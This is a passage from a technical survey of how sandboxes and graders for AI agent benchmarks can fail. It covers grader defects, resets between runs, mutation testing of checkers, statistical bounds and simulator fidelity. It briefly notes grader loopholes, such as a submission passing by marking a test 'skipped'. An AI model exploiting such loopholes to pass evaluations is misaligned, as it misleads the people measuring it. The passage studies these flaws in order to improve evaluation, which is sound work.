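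To test how the grader would respond if an agent reached the suspended-line defect, the researchers edited 1,120 gold paths so that each one suspended the line, added data and then resumed the line. All of them passed with the defective tool and failed with a repaired tool that blocks adding data to a suspended line. The grader therefore passes such a path only when the tool is defective. The 1,120 figure is just the number of paths edited, so it does not estimate how often agents behave this way.

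Exposure can also make a defect look more serious than it is. The airline grader compares the entire database with the expected one, so all 50 airline tasks are exposed to the missing seat release. The researchers built six paths that reached this defect. None changed a verdict, because the extra booking on each path already made the databases differ.

The researchers did not have the agents' transcripts for this part of the study. An evaluator who has them could search for calls that add data to a suspended line, count the runs that reached the defect, and regrade only those runs.

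### Resets and separation between runs

The audit produced no data on resets because its software rebuilt each environment from scratch, and none of the benchmarks' tool files had a function to restore the starting state. Other studies show why resets need separate checks.

*BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) used language-model agents to build software-engineering benchmarks. After each stage, its framework reran the agent's scripts in a fresh container. Of the 198 test problems the agents completed, 108 had failed at least one of these reruns. There were 170 failures in total, and 82 of them came from builds that relied on something left over in the agent's own container. The framework accepted a problem only after its scripts had worked in a fresh container, so these failures did not reach the final benchmark.

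The grader can still be faulty even when the container is fresh. Bouzenia and Pradel inspected 40 of the problems by hand and found six in which the command that gives the overall verdict missed special cases. For example, a submission could pass by marking the relevant test as "skipped", because no test then failed.

State left over from one trial can also affect the next. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) tested this in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* using scripted runs without a model. In each pair, run A asks a service to save a value, which the service does sometimes after a delay. Run B then starts with fresh task data but uses the same service. A's change altered B's score in all 150 pairs with a delay, out of 200 pairs in total. The count therefore reflects the experiment's design and doesn't estimate how often this happens in published benchmarks. The number fell to 0 of 200 when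 each run had its own storage. It also fell to 0 with a verified reset, which waits for A's change to finish, restores the starting value and checks it.

Without the wait, a pending change can undo a reset. Suppose the agent in the bucket example asks to delete `old-logs`, and the sandbox restores the bucket while the deletion is still queued. The bucket would disappear again during the next trial. The delay can also cause grading errors. When Casheekar and Tangirala scored the delayed changes as soon as the run ended, all 150 counted as failures, although every one later succeeded.

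Their review of ten public benchmarks and evaluation protocols suggests that readers often cannot check for these problems. The documentation clearly described a reset or a deliberate decision to keep state for eight of them, but gave explicit evidence that runs were separate for only three. For six, it did not cover what happens to unfinished operations. Only one person coded the documentation, and private software may have safeguards that the documentation omits. The missing information still matters because the earlier calculation of the chance of three successes in a row assumes that one trial does not affect the next.

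A thorough reset has to restore more than files. In Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, an earlier agent can also change the installed packages, configuration and running programs. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tests how well agents continue from such a state. It saves the container's files and running programs, and starts each run from an independent copy. It is therefore possible to rewind a single container to the middle of a task, though rewinding a whole cluster would probably be harder.

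### Testing the checker

If a checker finds nothing, the environment may be sound or the checker may be weak. Mutation testing helps to tell these apart. Testers make copies of the software, called mutants, each with one small fault, and count how many the checker detects.

Bellibatlu and colleagues inserted 51 faults, drawn from defect classes they had defined, into real benchmark tools. The checker detected 11 and missed 33, and the other 7 ended in errors or could not be tested. For 29 of the 33 misses, the contract already had a clause covering the fault, but no probe revealed any difference in the tool's behaviour. Some of those 29 faults may have been harmless. Catching the others would have required better probes rather than more clauses.

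They also ran a general mutation program on a small toy environment, without regard to their defect classes. The checker failed to detect 225 of the 229 mutations that changed how a tool behaved. In 119 cases no clause covered the change, in 86 the probes never reached a state that would reveal it, and in 20 the checker crashed. The researchers note that their counting method may somewhat overstate the rate of undetected mutations.

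The violations the checker reported were usually real. None of its 25 flags on inserted faults was false, though a sample of that size is compatible with up to about 13% of flags being false. The checker also wrongly flagged two of five valid inputs that the researchers had designed to look like defects. One was a hotel booking with the same date written with and without seconds. Both versions left the same state, which the checker's rule treats as a sign that the tool ignores the date. A flag is therefore a good reason to read the code, but it does not prove that there is a defect.

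A checker can miss a fault even if it passes a correct program and fails a broken one, which is how people often validate checkers. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (Xu and Tao, 2026) gives an example. Xu and Tao wrote eleven checks for chat software that must cope with messages arriving twice or out of order. The checks passed the correct version and failed a version full of faults. But when Xu and Tao removed only the code that recognises repeated messages, all eleven still passed, because another safeguard happened to block the repeats in every test.

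Xu and Tao added a twelfth check, froze the set, and asked someone who had not designed the test inputs to specify ten new faults. The checks caught five. Three of the others had no effect on the tests, so stronger checks on the same inputs could not have caught them. One of these three made the software ignore capitalization when comparing session names, but no test used two names that differed only in capitalization. The last two faults corrupted the software's internal state in a place that none of the checks examined. Xu and Tao then added five new inputs, and the existing checks caught all ten faults. They describe this as a repair and do not claim that the new set would catch all of ten unfamiliar faults.

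Other published detection rates need the same caution. *GameEngineBench* (2026) tested its graders with 567 mutants, but its developers had also used those mutants to find and fix weak tests, and they call the resulting rate optimistic. In *VerifierBench* (2026), the tests for all 222 tasks detect every mutation on a fixed list, but the benchmark kept only tasks that met this condition. In contrast, *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* reports that about a third of inserted faults (5,929 of 17,857) went undetected in one run of its task generator. A deployer who wants to know how much a provider's checks would miss should ask for mutants written by someone else after the provider has frozen the checks.

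### What a clean result shows

Suppose an evaluator runs *n* probes and every one comes back clean. If each probe has a probability *p* of revealing a failure, the chance of *n* clean results is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, derives a 95% upper bound by finding the *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

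The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. With 300 clean probes, the bound is about 1%.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, lists the conditions for this bound: independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Probes of a sandbox can easily violate these conditions. For example, deleting the same empty bucket 300 times in a mock that always responds the same way amounts to one probe. The bound also doesn't apply to probes that someone picked by hand or that a program generated to match each clause, because they are not drawn at random.

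Even with random probes, the bound covers only the mix of situations from which the evaluator drew them. Let *Q*(*x*) be the share of probes in situation *x* and *A*(*x*) the share of the agent's calls in that situation. If *A*(*x*) is never more than *k* times *Q*(*x*), then

$$p_A \le k\,p_Q \lesssim \frac{3k}{n}$$

where *p<sub>Q</sub>* is the failure rate among probes and *p<sub>A</sub>* the rate among the agent's calls. Suppose 1% of the 300 probes try to delete a full bucket, but 30% of the agent's deletions involve one. Then *k* is 30 and the bound rises from 1% to 30%, which allows every deletion of a full bucket to go wrong. If no probe tries a full bucket, no value of *k* works and the clean results give no bound at all.

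A low failure rate per call can still affect many trials. If each call independently had a 1% chance of hitting a defect, an agent making 50 calls would have about a 40% chance of hitting at least one. The bound on the true failure rate assumes that the checks detect every failure. If they detected only a quarter of them, the bound would be four times as high.

A tool that passes a check may be only slightly less likely to be defective than an unchecked one. Suppose 20 of 100 tools are defective, and a checker catches a quarter of the defective ones and raises no false alarms. It flags 5 tools and passes 95, of which 15 are still defective. A tool that passes therefore has about a 16% chance of being defective, compared with 20% before the check. Bellibatlu and colleagues' checker caught about a quarter of the faults inserted in real tools, counting only the faults it either caught or missed.

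An environment conforms only if every clause of its contract holds in every situation the contract covers. One confirmed violation therefore disproves conformance, but clean probes can prove it only if the environment is small enough to check completely. Otherwise, they may have missed a situation where a clause fails. An evaluator could completely check a recording that gives fixed answers to a fixed list of queries, for example, by trying every query. Once an agent can change the environment's state, there are usually too many possible sequences of calls to try them all.

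## Fidelity and how it is measured

Fidelity is the agreement between an environment's responses and production's in the same state, and it is separate from conformance. It covers the next state, the observation and, when outcomes are random, their probabilities.

An environment can conform to its contract without being faithful to the real service. *MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) compared ways of imitating the small services that make up an online shop. One of them, a payment service, declines any charge above $100. Suppose a contract, drawn from the published interface, requires only that every well-formed charge gets a 200 reply with a field showing whether the payment went through. A mock generated from that interface could approve a charge of $100.01 and still satisfy the contract. The real service would decline the charge, and an agent tested on the mock would never have to handle that refusal.

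In the opposite case, production departs from its own documentation. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe et al., 2026) built imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other office services, checked them against replies captured from real accounts, and recorded 65 quirks of the real interfaces. Suppose one such quirk is that a live service returns a 404 where its documentation specifies a 403. A mock that copies the quirk is faithful to production but violates any contract taken from the documentation. If the test is meant to predict behaviour in production, the provider should correct the contract clause rather than the mock.

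### Where the two systems can differ

The notation used earlier is based on states, actions, transitions and rewards, which together form a Markov decision process in reinforcement learning. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses these elements and the agent's observations to sort the differences between a simulation and reality into four channels. The invented examples below concern the agent that deletes storage buckets.

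| Channel | What can differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What the agent sees of the same state | The sandbox lists all buckets in one reply. Production lists them in pages, and the agent must ask for the next page. |
| Action | Which calls the agent can make | The sandbox offers three storage tools. Production offers forty, some with nearly identical names. |
| Transition | What a call does to the state | A deletion in production sometimes times out halfway. In the sandbox it always finishes. |
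| Reward | What counts as success, and at what cost | The grader counts deleted buckets. The company also pays for every request. |

The observation channel corresponds to *O* and the transition channel to *P*, so these two make up fidelity in the narrow sense. The reward channel belongs to the grader. The action channel matters because a sandbox can return the correct response to every call and still make it easier for the agent to choose which call to make.

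Some differences in the observation channel come from the user instead of the tools. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which changing the instructions from English to Chinese raised the error rate on tool calls from 13.5% to 28.5% for GPT-5 and from 5.5% to 46.5% for Qwen3-Next-80B. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in its arguments in the user's language when the tool expected English. Comparing tool replies would not reveal this problem, because the tools behave the same way in both languages.

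### Replaying the same calls in both systems

The standard way to measure fidelity is differential testing, which means giving two systems the same input and examining any difference in what they do. For an agent's tools it has four steps:

1. Record calls to the real service, with the replies and any changes to stored data.
2. Before each call, put the simulator into the state the real service was in when it received that call.
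3. Make the same call in the simulator.
4. Compare the outcome (success or failure), the content of the reply and the resulting state.

The second step matters because the right reply usually depends on what happened before. The first request to delete an empty bucket should return a 204, and an identical second request should return a 404. According to *Mining Service Behavior for Stateful Service Emulation* (2025), one common type of simulator uses only the incoming request and ignores the service's state, so it cannot answer both requests correctly. Skipping this step can also make a good simulator look bad. If a recorded call books a meeting with an employee who does not exist in the simulator, the call will fail even if the booking code is accurate.

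The comparison needs a rule about which differences count, because even two runs of the production system differ in their timestamps and generated identifiers. Zhang first required the same status codes and the same structure in every reply, then checked the values that the calling program would read. Fixed rules settled most cases, and a panel of two language models judged the unclear ones. Of 330 runs of the best simulator, 324 matched in structure, but only 304 also matched in values. Runs that matched only in structure contained errors such as a wrong lifetime for a payment token.

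In *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, Mazhar, Alam and colleagues (2025) applied differential testing to Azurite, Microsoft's emulator of its Azure storage services, and LocalStack, a third-party emulator of Amazon's cloud. They generated sequences of calls and sent each one to both the emulator and the real cloud. Earlier calls in a sequence set up the state for later ones, so the researchers did not need to rebuild it before each call. They stopped a sequence at its first mismatch. They found mismatches in 94 of 255 operations, or 37%. An operation counted if any test exposed a mismatch, so this does not mean that 37% of calls go wrong.

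Three of their mismatches would affect an agent's score in different ways. Azurite accepted an upload with a badly formed source address, which Azure rejected, so a careless agent could pass in the sandbox and fail in production. LocalStack rejected a valid request to set up inventory reports for a bucket, which would make a competent agent fail. Both LocalStack and Amazon refused to copy a file with an invalid name, but Amazon returned a 400, which indicates a bad request, while LocalStack returned a 500, which indicates a server fault. An agent might sensibly correct the name after a 400 but repeat the same call after a 500.

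Some of the mismatches were ordinary bugs, but others came from gaps in the specifications that emulator developers use. The official description of Azure's file storage constrains the values of only 63 of 107 parameters and does not cover behaviour such as whether an operation finishes before the reply arrives.

### Observed behaviour and documentation

If documentation leaves out so much, a simulator built from recorded behaviour should do better than one built from documentation alone. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 14 tools that connect agents to Lark, a workplace collaboration suite. Annotators wrote valid calls and ran them on the live service. A language model altered those calls so that they should fail, for example by omitting a required field or exceeding a numerical limit. The researchers ran these calls as well. A language model then used the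 recorded replies to write Python code that imitates each tool. The researchers also built a second set of simulators from the documentation alone.

They tested both sets on 50 real traces, 25 successful and 25 failed. Before each replay, they worked out what state Lark must have been in and loaded it into the simulator.

| Result | Built from observed behaviour | Built from documentation |
|---|---|---|
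| Real successes that also succeeded in the simulator | 23 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Real failures that also failed in the simulator | 24 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Overall agreement | 94% | 58% |
| Similarity of the replies' text, on four measures from 0 to 1 | 0.74 to 0.87 | 0.21 to 0.32 |

The simulators built from documentation did only slightly better than chance, which would give about 50% agreement. They rejected more than half of the calls that Lark had accepted, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to constraints that the language model made up.

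The 94% is less precise than it looks. The Wilson interval is a standard way to find which true rates are compatible with an observed share *p̂* of *n* trials:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

At 95% confidence (*z* = 1.96), 47 agreements in 50 give an interval of about 84% to 98%. For the simulators built from documentation, the interval is about 44% to 71%. The intervals do not overlap, so the advantage of observed behaviour is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true agreement could be well below the measured 94%.

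Half of the traces were failures by design, but an agent's calls in ordinary use may fail much less often. The difference matters little for the better simulators. If only 10% of real calls failed, their expected agreement would be 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 96%, or about 92%. By the same calculation, expected agreement for the simulators built from documentation would fall to 50%. The 92% agreement on successful traces comes from only 25 traces, though, so its interval is wide, from about 75% to 98%.

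Rebuilding the state before each call is a more serious limitation. It was the right choice for testing the tools' logic, but nobody corrects the state between calls while an agent is working. Suppose a simulated calendar stores a meeting at the wrong time and reports success. When the agent later looks up the meeting, it gets a wrong answer even if the lookup tool is perfect. A test that restores the correct state before every call cannot detect this error. The researchers also rebuilt the state themselves, using traces that showed how each call had ended, and they tested only one application. The result would be weaker still if they had also used any of the 50 traces to build the simulators.

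Zhang's experiment supports the general conclusion for a different kind of simulator, one that uses a language model to compose each reply when the request arrives. Across 14 pairs of calling program and service, the simulator returned the right values in an average of 93% of test scenarios with access to the service's source code and 18% without it. Two stronger models fixed only 11 of the 90 scenarios that had failed without the code, but a single example of a real reply raised the share with the right structure from 33% to 77%. The simulator mainly lacked information, so a provider who imitates a commercial service without access to its code would probably gain more from recorded replies than from a better model. The scenarios concentrated on errors and unusual cases, and the services were small, so the 93% and 18% figures are not estimates of accuracy on everyday calls to a large cloud.

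### From one call to a whole run

Mismatches add up over a run, just as defects do. With 94% agreement per call and independent mismatches, the chance that twenty replies all agree with production would be

$$0.94^{20}\approx 0.29.$$

The two ends of the Wilson interval give about 3% and 66%, so we can conclude very little from the Lark test about runs of that length. Independence is also doubtful, since a simulator with one faulty tool will be wrong every time an agent uses that tool. Up to 94% of runs could be free of mismatches if the mismatches all fell in the same few runs, but there might be no such runs if they were spread evenly.

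What an evaluator needs to know is how far the success rate could shift. Let ε be the mismatch per step, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the sandbox and production give to any set of responses, over every state and call. A response here includes both the next state and the observation. Now imagine one agent attempting the same task in both systems, with the element of chance arranged so that the two systems respond alike whenever they can. While the two records are identical, the agent makes the same choice in both. The chance that the responses differ for the first time at the next step is therefore at most ε. Over *H* steps, the chance that they ever differ is at most the sum of these chances, or *H*ε. If they never differ, the two runs have the same record and the same grader gives them the same verdict. Therefore

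$$|J_{\text{sandbox}}-J_{\text{production}}|\ \le\ H\varepsilon,$$

where both success rates use the same tasks and the same grader.

With 20 steps and a mismatch of 0.06, the bound is 20 × 0.06 = 1.2. Two success rates cannot differ by more than 1, so this bound rules nothing out.

The sum is too large partly because it counts some runs twice, even though a run can diverge for the first time only once. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) removes this double counting from a well-known result about how errors in a model of an environment affect estimates of an agent's performance. Applied here, the same argument replaces *H*ε with 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*H*</sup>, which is about 0.71 for the same numbers. An agent that scored 80% in the sandbox could then succeed anywhere from 9% to 100% of the time in production. This bound cannot be tightened without further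 assumptions, because it is reached when one system always stays in a good state and the other has a chance ε, at every step, of falling permanently into a bad one.

To guarantee that the two success rates differ by at most 5 percentage points over 20 steps, the mismatch would have to be at most 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, or one call in 400. The tighter formula barely changes this figure. By the 3/*n* rule, an evaluator would need about 1,200 suitable replays with no mismatches to support a rate that low, compared with the 50 traces in the Lark test. Even using 0.06 was generous, because the bound requires the worst mismatch over all states and calls, while the Lark figure is an average and counts only whether each call succeeded or failed.

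### Which mismatches matter

The derivation does not really need the worst case. A mismatch in a state that the agent never reaches cannot change its score, so the bound can use the average mismatch over the calls the agent actually makes:

$$|J_{\text{sandbox}}-J_{\text{production}}|\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\,[\,\varepsilon(h_t,a_t)\,]$$

Here *h<sub>t</sub>* is everything that has happened in the sandbox run before step *t*, and *a<sub>t</sub>* is the call the agent makes next. An evaluator could estimate this sum by replaying calls from the agent's sandbox runs against the real service, in a test account set up to match the sandbox's state.

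Calls collected from a different agent are a weaker guide to fidelity. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the bound for models built from collected data. It has one term for the model's error on that data and another for how far the evaluated agent's behaviour differs from the behaviour that produced it. A provider's fidelity figure could therefore go out of date when a new agent is tested, even if the sandbox and production stay the same.

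The simulator in *Firefly* (2026) answers an agent's calls from a store of recorded replies and uses a language model to handle calls that are similar to a recorded one. Of the replies that reached agents, 78.9% were exact copies of real ones. In successful runs, 75.8% of the agents' calls exactly matched the reference calls, but in failed runs 66.8% of calls deviated from the recordings in major ways. The recordings therefore cover the least where agents go wrong, which is the part of the test a cautious deployer would most like to trust. Some of those agents may even have failed because the simulator returns an error when no recording applies, whereas production might have accepted the same call.

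But many of the mismatches an agent encounters are harmless. The bound assumes that any difference in a response could turn a success into a failure, but an agent may ignore the field that differs or recover at the next step. Mazhar and colleagues ran the tests of ten open-source projects on both the emulators and the real clouds. In five projects, every test gave the same result on both, despite mismatches in over a third of the operations they had examined. In another project, Durabletask, mismatches affected 78% of the tests. The number of mismatched operations therefore doesn't reliably predict how a particular piece of software will be affected.

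It may be an even poorer predictor for agents. An ordinary program typically checks the status code of a failed call and ignores the wording of the error message. A language model reads the message and may change its plan because of it, so a difference in wording that is harmless to a program can affect an agent.

To find out whether a mismatch matters, an evaluator could replace the sandbox's reply with production's, let the agent continue from there, and compare the verdicts over several trials. Doing this for every mismatch would take many runs, but it would be manageable for the few that an agent encounters often. Mazhar and colleagues built a less demanding remedy for software tests, a tool that sends tests that use mismatched operations to the real cloud and runs the others on the emulator. For agents, this would give up some of the safety that led evaluators to use a sandbox.

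### Structural and functional measures

A structural measure of fidelity compares the parts of a sandbox and the real system, such as the fields in a reply, the layout of a page or the arrangement of a network. A functional measure compares what someone can do with them, for instance whether the same tests pass in both. A sandbox can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

In *WebAnything*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) built copies of websites automatically and compared them with copies from WebHarbor, a project that uses human help. On five sites, the automatic copies looked more like the originals. Human judges who did not know which copy was which preferred them in 12 of 14 comparisons and called the other two ties. But the automatic copies passed 63.3% of the interaction tests, such as searching and filling in forms, while WebHarbor's passed 76.7%. A deployer who judged the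 copies from screenshots would therefore have picked the ones that let an agent do less.

In *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments*, Grynets, Fursov and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the deployment files for three multi-service applications without seeing the developers' own files. All three applications worked from end to end, although one first needed a newer version of a programming language. But the model consistently left out the divisions between networks and the limits on which services outsiders could reach.

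Functional measures are closer to what an evaluator wants to know, but they can be coarse. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) compares real apps with synthetic copies by counting how many different screens an agent passes through to complete a task. The counts were similarly distributed, with an average of about 5.6 screens in the copies, though real apps sometimes needed more because of pop-ups and loading screens. However, two runs with the same count can involve quite different decisions. The comparison also excludes runs of more than 20 steps to filter out aimless wandering, but agents that get lost are the most likely to reach poorly copied parts of an app.

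Zhang ran eight end-to-end functional tests against the real services and the simulator, and every test gave the same result in both. With so few tests, a true disagreement rate of up to about 31% is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence.

Structural measures remain useful because an agent can try things that no functional test covers. In an environment like the ones Grynets and colleagues generated, every request made through the application may work as intended, but an agent that tries to connect directly to the database might succeed where production would block it. The evaluator would then be unable to observe how the agent responds to a blocked connection.

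## Which properties of production infrastructure a sandbox can reproduce

A sandbox can reproduce some properties of production more faithfully than others. It can copy a service's error codes exactly but have nothing like its peak traffic or its ten-year-old database. A deployer therefore needs to know which properties the sandbox reproduces and how this was checked.

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from a study that did not involve AI agents. Fagbola (2026), in *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform*, compared two versions of the same banking software, one split into nine services and the other combined into three programs. Both ran on a single computer set up to imitate their deployment on Amazon's cloud (AWS). Fagbola listed what stood in for each part of AWS and recorded where the imitation distorted the results.

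### API behaviour

A provider can copy a service's programming interface (its API) one operation at a time, and check the copy by replaying recorded calls. When a copy falls short, it is usually because operations are missing. For ClawsBench, the imitation office services described earlier, Li and colleagues implemented 45 of the 83 operations in Slack's API. The share of an agent's calls that would work could be higher or lower than that 54%, because agents use some operations far more than others. The researchers captured or refreshed their recordings of the real services within two weeks of the evaluation runs, which limited how far the services could have changed in the meantime. They also documented two differences that they didn't fix. One is that the sandbox uses a different address from Google's for comments on a document, so an agent that calls Google's address could fail in the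 sandbox and succeed in production.

Replacing a real cloud with an emulator solves practical problems but removes some of the cloud's behaviour. In the benchmark IaC-Eval, a language model writes infrastructure code, which specifies the servers, networks and storage that the program Terraform should create. The original benchmark checked this code by contacting AWS. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, found this setup hard to reproduce. Users had to manage AWS accounts and credentials, and they risked creating real resources by accident. Network delays and rate limits slowed the runs, and results could depend on an account's settings.

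Replacing AWS with LocalStack, one of the two emulators in which Mazhar and colleagues found mismatches, removed the accounts and their restrictions, the network delay and the rate limits. All of these affect infrastructure code in production. For example, valid code that requests a hundred servers may still fail because the company's account allows only fifty, but an emulator without that quota would accept it. The substitution is reasonable for a benchmark that tests whether a model can write valid code, but poorly suited to testing an agent that has to operate an account.

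The original benchmark also had faults, even though it used the real cloud. When Nekrasov and colleagues ran its reference solutions, only 59% passed `terraform plan`, the step in which Terraform determines what it would change. The causes included script errors and missing packages, which the researchers then corrected.

Fagbola used a different emulator, moto, for AWS's messaging, file storage and secrets services. The paper states that moto models the services' APIs but not their latency or throttling (slowing or refusing requests from a caller who sends too many). A contract needs statements like this, which declare how the sandbox differs from production. An agent tested on moto would never receive a throttled reply, so the test could not show whether the agent waits before trying again.

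*A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) proposes generating emulators automatically from cloud companies' documentation, using fixed abstractions to constrain the generated code. Developers often test their management programs on the real cloud, which the paper describes as slow and expensive. A learned emulator might cover far more operations than a hand-written one, but it could lack whatever the documentation omits. The Lark simulators that Wang and colleagues built from documentation did poorly, so evaluators have reason to replay real calls before they trust a learned emulator.

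### Permissions and configuration

Cloud platforms store permission rules as text or settings, so a provider can often export them from production. The provider then has to check that the sandbox enforces them, by using several identities to make calls that the sandbox should refuse.

Fagbola called 231 read operations as five callers, including an administrator, a user with no role and a caller who had not logged in. In a separate test, Fagbola inserted faults into the software to see which ones the checks would catch. One fault removed a permission filter from the part that handles transactions. Only one probe's result changed. The user with no role could now read something the software should have refused, which probes run only as the administrator would have missed.

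Rules set above the level of the copied account are harder to reproduce. A company may forbid an action across its organisation even though an individual account's settings allow it. If the provider exports only the account, the sandbox will permit the action.

Two systems with matching configuration files can still behave differently, because the same rule can have different effects in different software. In Fagbola's comparison of the two versions, 230 of the 231 read operations gave matching results. The exception came from nginx, the program standing in for Amazon's load balancer, which directs each request to the right service. Nginx had the same path rules as the load balancer. But when a request arrived without a final slash, nginx redirected the caller to the address with the slash, and the login token was lost along the way. Every caller got an error meaning "not logged in". Amazon's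 load balancer forwards such a request without redirecting it.

A setting can also be present but wrong. One of Fagbola's inserted faults connected the software to the wrong database, and another gave it login settings that did not match those of the system issuing the logins. Tests of the software's behaviour caught both faults, but its own checks missed them because they verified only that the settings existed.

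The provider must also copy the configuration from production. Many companies keep a separate staging environment, a copy of production for testing that has its own settings. When Fagbola combined the parts of the banking software, they conflicted on 12 settings in their staging files and 10 in their production files, so a sandbox built from the staging files would not have had quite the same conflicts as production.

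### Topology and hardware

Topology is the arrangement of machines and the connections between them. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) matches the type of environment to each of its 12 tasks. Tasks about applications can run in containers, tasks that depend on several machines use clusters of virtual machines, and tasks about hardware use physical servers whose power the agent can control remotely. According to the paper, a container cannot replace a physical machine in a test of power control, and a single process cannot reproduce a failure that depends on the state of another machine.

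The 18 tested combinations of agent and model had mean scores from 45.5% to 89.2%. Even the strongest combination completed only 77.8% of its attempts perfectly.

Physical servers still do not reproduce a managed cluster, in which a cloud company runs Kubernetes for its customers and connects it to the company's own network. In a managed cluster, a program may fail to start because the surrounding network has run out of addresses. To find the cause, an agent has to examine both Kubernetes and the cloud network, and it needs permission to do so. Gao and colleagues plan to add tasks on Amazon's and Microsoft's managed clusters, but their published results include none. For each such environment, they intend to specify the software versions, how the network assigns addresses, the permissions and the layout, because naming the cloud does not determine these details.

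Computer networks raise a similar problem, because each equipment vendor has its own software. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) reimplements five networks that practitioners had published as lab exercises. Each has between 15 and 32 devices, and four represent enterprise or campus networks. The copies run in Kathará, an emulator that uses containers as network devices, with the open-source routing software FRR. The vendors' commands and access rules do not map one-to-one onto this software, so the researchers had to translate them. They report verifying that the copies kept the original topology.

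As a control, the paper uses three networks from an earlier benchmark, NIKA, that already ran in Kathará. It argues that if an agent does worse on the five translated networks, the complexity of real configurations is the cause, because both groups use the same software. The control helps rule out the shared software as the cause, but it can't rule out mistakes in the translation, since only the five networks were translated. The groups also differ in size, as the controls have only 4 to 15 devices. A stronger control would be to inject the same faults into one of the original networks, running the vendor's software, and compare the agent's results there with those on the copy, though the original would still be a practice network rather than one that a company depends on.

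Running the vendors' software avoids the translation but takes more computing resources. *REAL*, by Xia, Li and colleagues, reports that emulators using unmodified router software preserve the peculiarities of each vendor's devices but need too much processing power and memory for large networks. Simulations that need fewer resources lose those peculiarities. *MirrorNet*, by Miao, Wang and colleagues, describes a framework designed to mirror Tencent's wide-area network, with more complete information about production than traditional emulators can access. An operator can gather that information about its own network, but an outside provider would need the operator to share it.

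### Data volume and history

Sandboxes usually start from a small prepared snapshot. Fagbola, for example, began every experiment with the same newly created database. A provider can check a snapshot's size, record count and structure against production. The small irregularities that a system acquires over time are much harder to reproduce.

The banking software had one such irregularity. Some of its updates delete database indexes, which speed up searches, and identify them by name. In one environment, three of 162 index names differed slightly from those in the code, and the mismatches stopped an update twice. A fresh sandbox built from the code would have the expected names, so an agent that rehearsed the update there would not encounter the problem.

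Copying the production database would preserve such details but also put customers' data in the sandbox. Replacing names and account numbers with invented ones reduces the privacy risk, though it can remove the unusual entries that cause errors, such as a name in an unexpected alphabet.

Other benchmarks remove history on purpose. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to write or repair the files that turn an application into a running service. When the agent submits, the benchmark collects only the declared files and destroys the environment the agent worked in, so a container the agent started by hand earns no credit. It then deploys the files in a fresh sandbox and checks whether they build, whether the services become ready and stay ready, whether they behave correctly, and whether they meet the specification. Seven models passed all four checks on 52.9% to 75.0% of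 the 136 tasks.

The replay is good evidence that the files are enough to rebuild the service. It says less about deploying to a running system that already has customers' data and an older version. Many of the tests also used Kubernetes clusters with a single node, which normally corresponds to one machine, so they could not test whether a service would keep running after losing a machine.

A sandbox can reproduce the time after a repair more easily than the years before it. Gao and colleagues restart the repaired service or machine to see whether the repair lasts, and check whether the agent has cleaned up after itself. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks that the repair worked immediately, 80.9% of the checks that it lasted, and 38.9% of the checks on cleanup. Not every task has all three kinds of check, so these figures do not show how many working repairs later failed. But every one of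 the 18 combinations of agent and model failed to clean up at least once, and a sandbox that shuts down as soon as the service works again would not reveal this.

### Traffic, latency and throttling

Programs that send artificial requests can reproduce production's traffic volume and mix of operations, and an evaluator can compare both with production logs. The volume matters even if the agent never looks at the traffic, because some failures occur only under load.

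Clark and colleagues created a self-sustaining overload in SREGym, using a hotel reservation application. They set its services to give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and to retry it up to 30 times. Then they sent 3,000 requests a second and briefly overloaded the processor. The requests timed out, the services retried them, and the retries kept the system overloaded after the disturbance had ended. Agents usually found the bad settings, but none also identified the capacity shortage that interacted with them.

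On a faster computer, the same traffic might never overload the system, so evaluators have to confirm in each run that the failure has occurred. Tseng and colleagues do this for their network faults by running a probe after each injection.

Delays are harder to reproduce because they depend on the hardware and on everything else running on it. Fagbola's imitation ran on one computer, so it had no network delay between machines, but it limited each program to the processor share it would have had on AWS. The first tool used for this let a program limited to one core use 1.62 cores. Fagbola discarded every timing measured with that tool and wrote a new limiter, which held the program to 0.96–0.97 cores under heavy load. A configuration file would have shown the correct limit with either tool.

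Even then, Fagbola presents the ratios between the two versions, not their absolute speeds, as the result. With 32 simulated clients, the combined version handled 379 reads a second and the nine-service version handled 167. A ratio is safer than an absolute figure, but it can still depend on what the sandbox leaves out. In the same test, 95% of reads finished within 135 milliseconds in the combined version and within 789 milliseconds in the nine-service version, a ratio of 0.17. If a real network added 50 milliseconds to every read in both versions, the ratio would rise to 0.22.

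A sandbox's resources can change an agent's score, particularly if the test has a time limit. In SREGym, agents ran about 19 to 28 commands to inspect the system before they first tried to repair it. If each command took ten seconds longer in production, they would need another three to five minutes of the 30-minute limit. FDE-Bench limits each command to ten minutes. A build that takes nine minutes on one machine would exceed this limit on a machine that is 20% slower, and the agent would appear less capable. FDE-Bench's published results include some runs from an earlier host, so hardware differences could have affected some of them.

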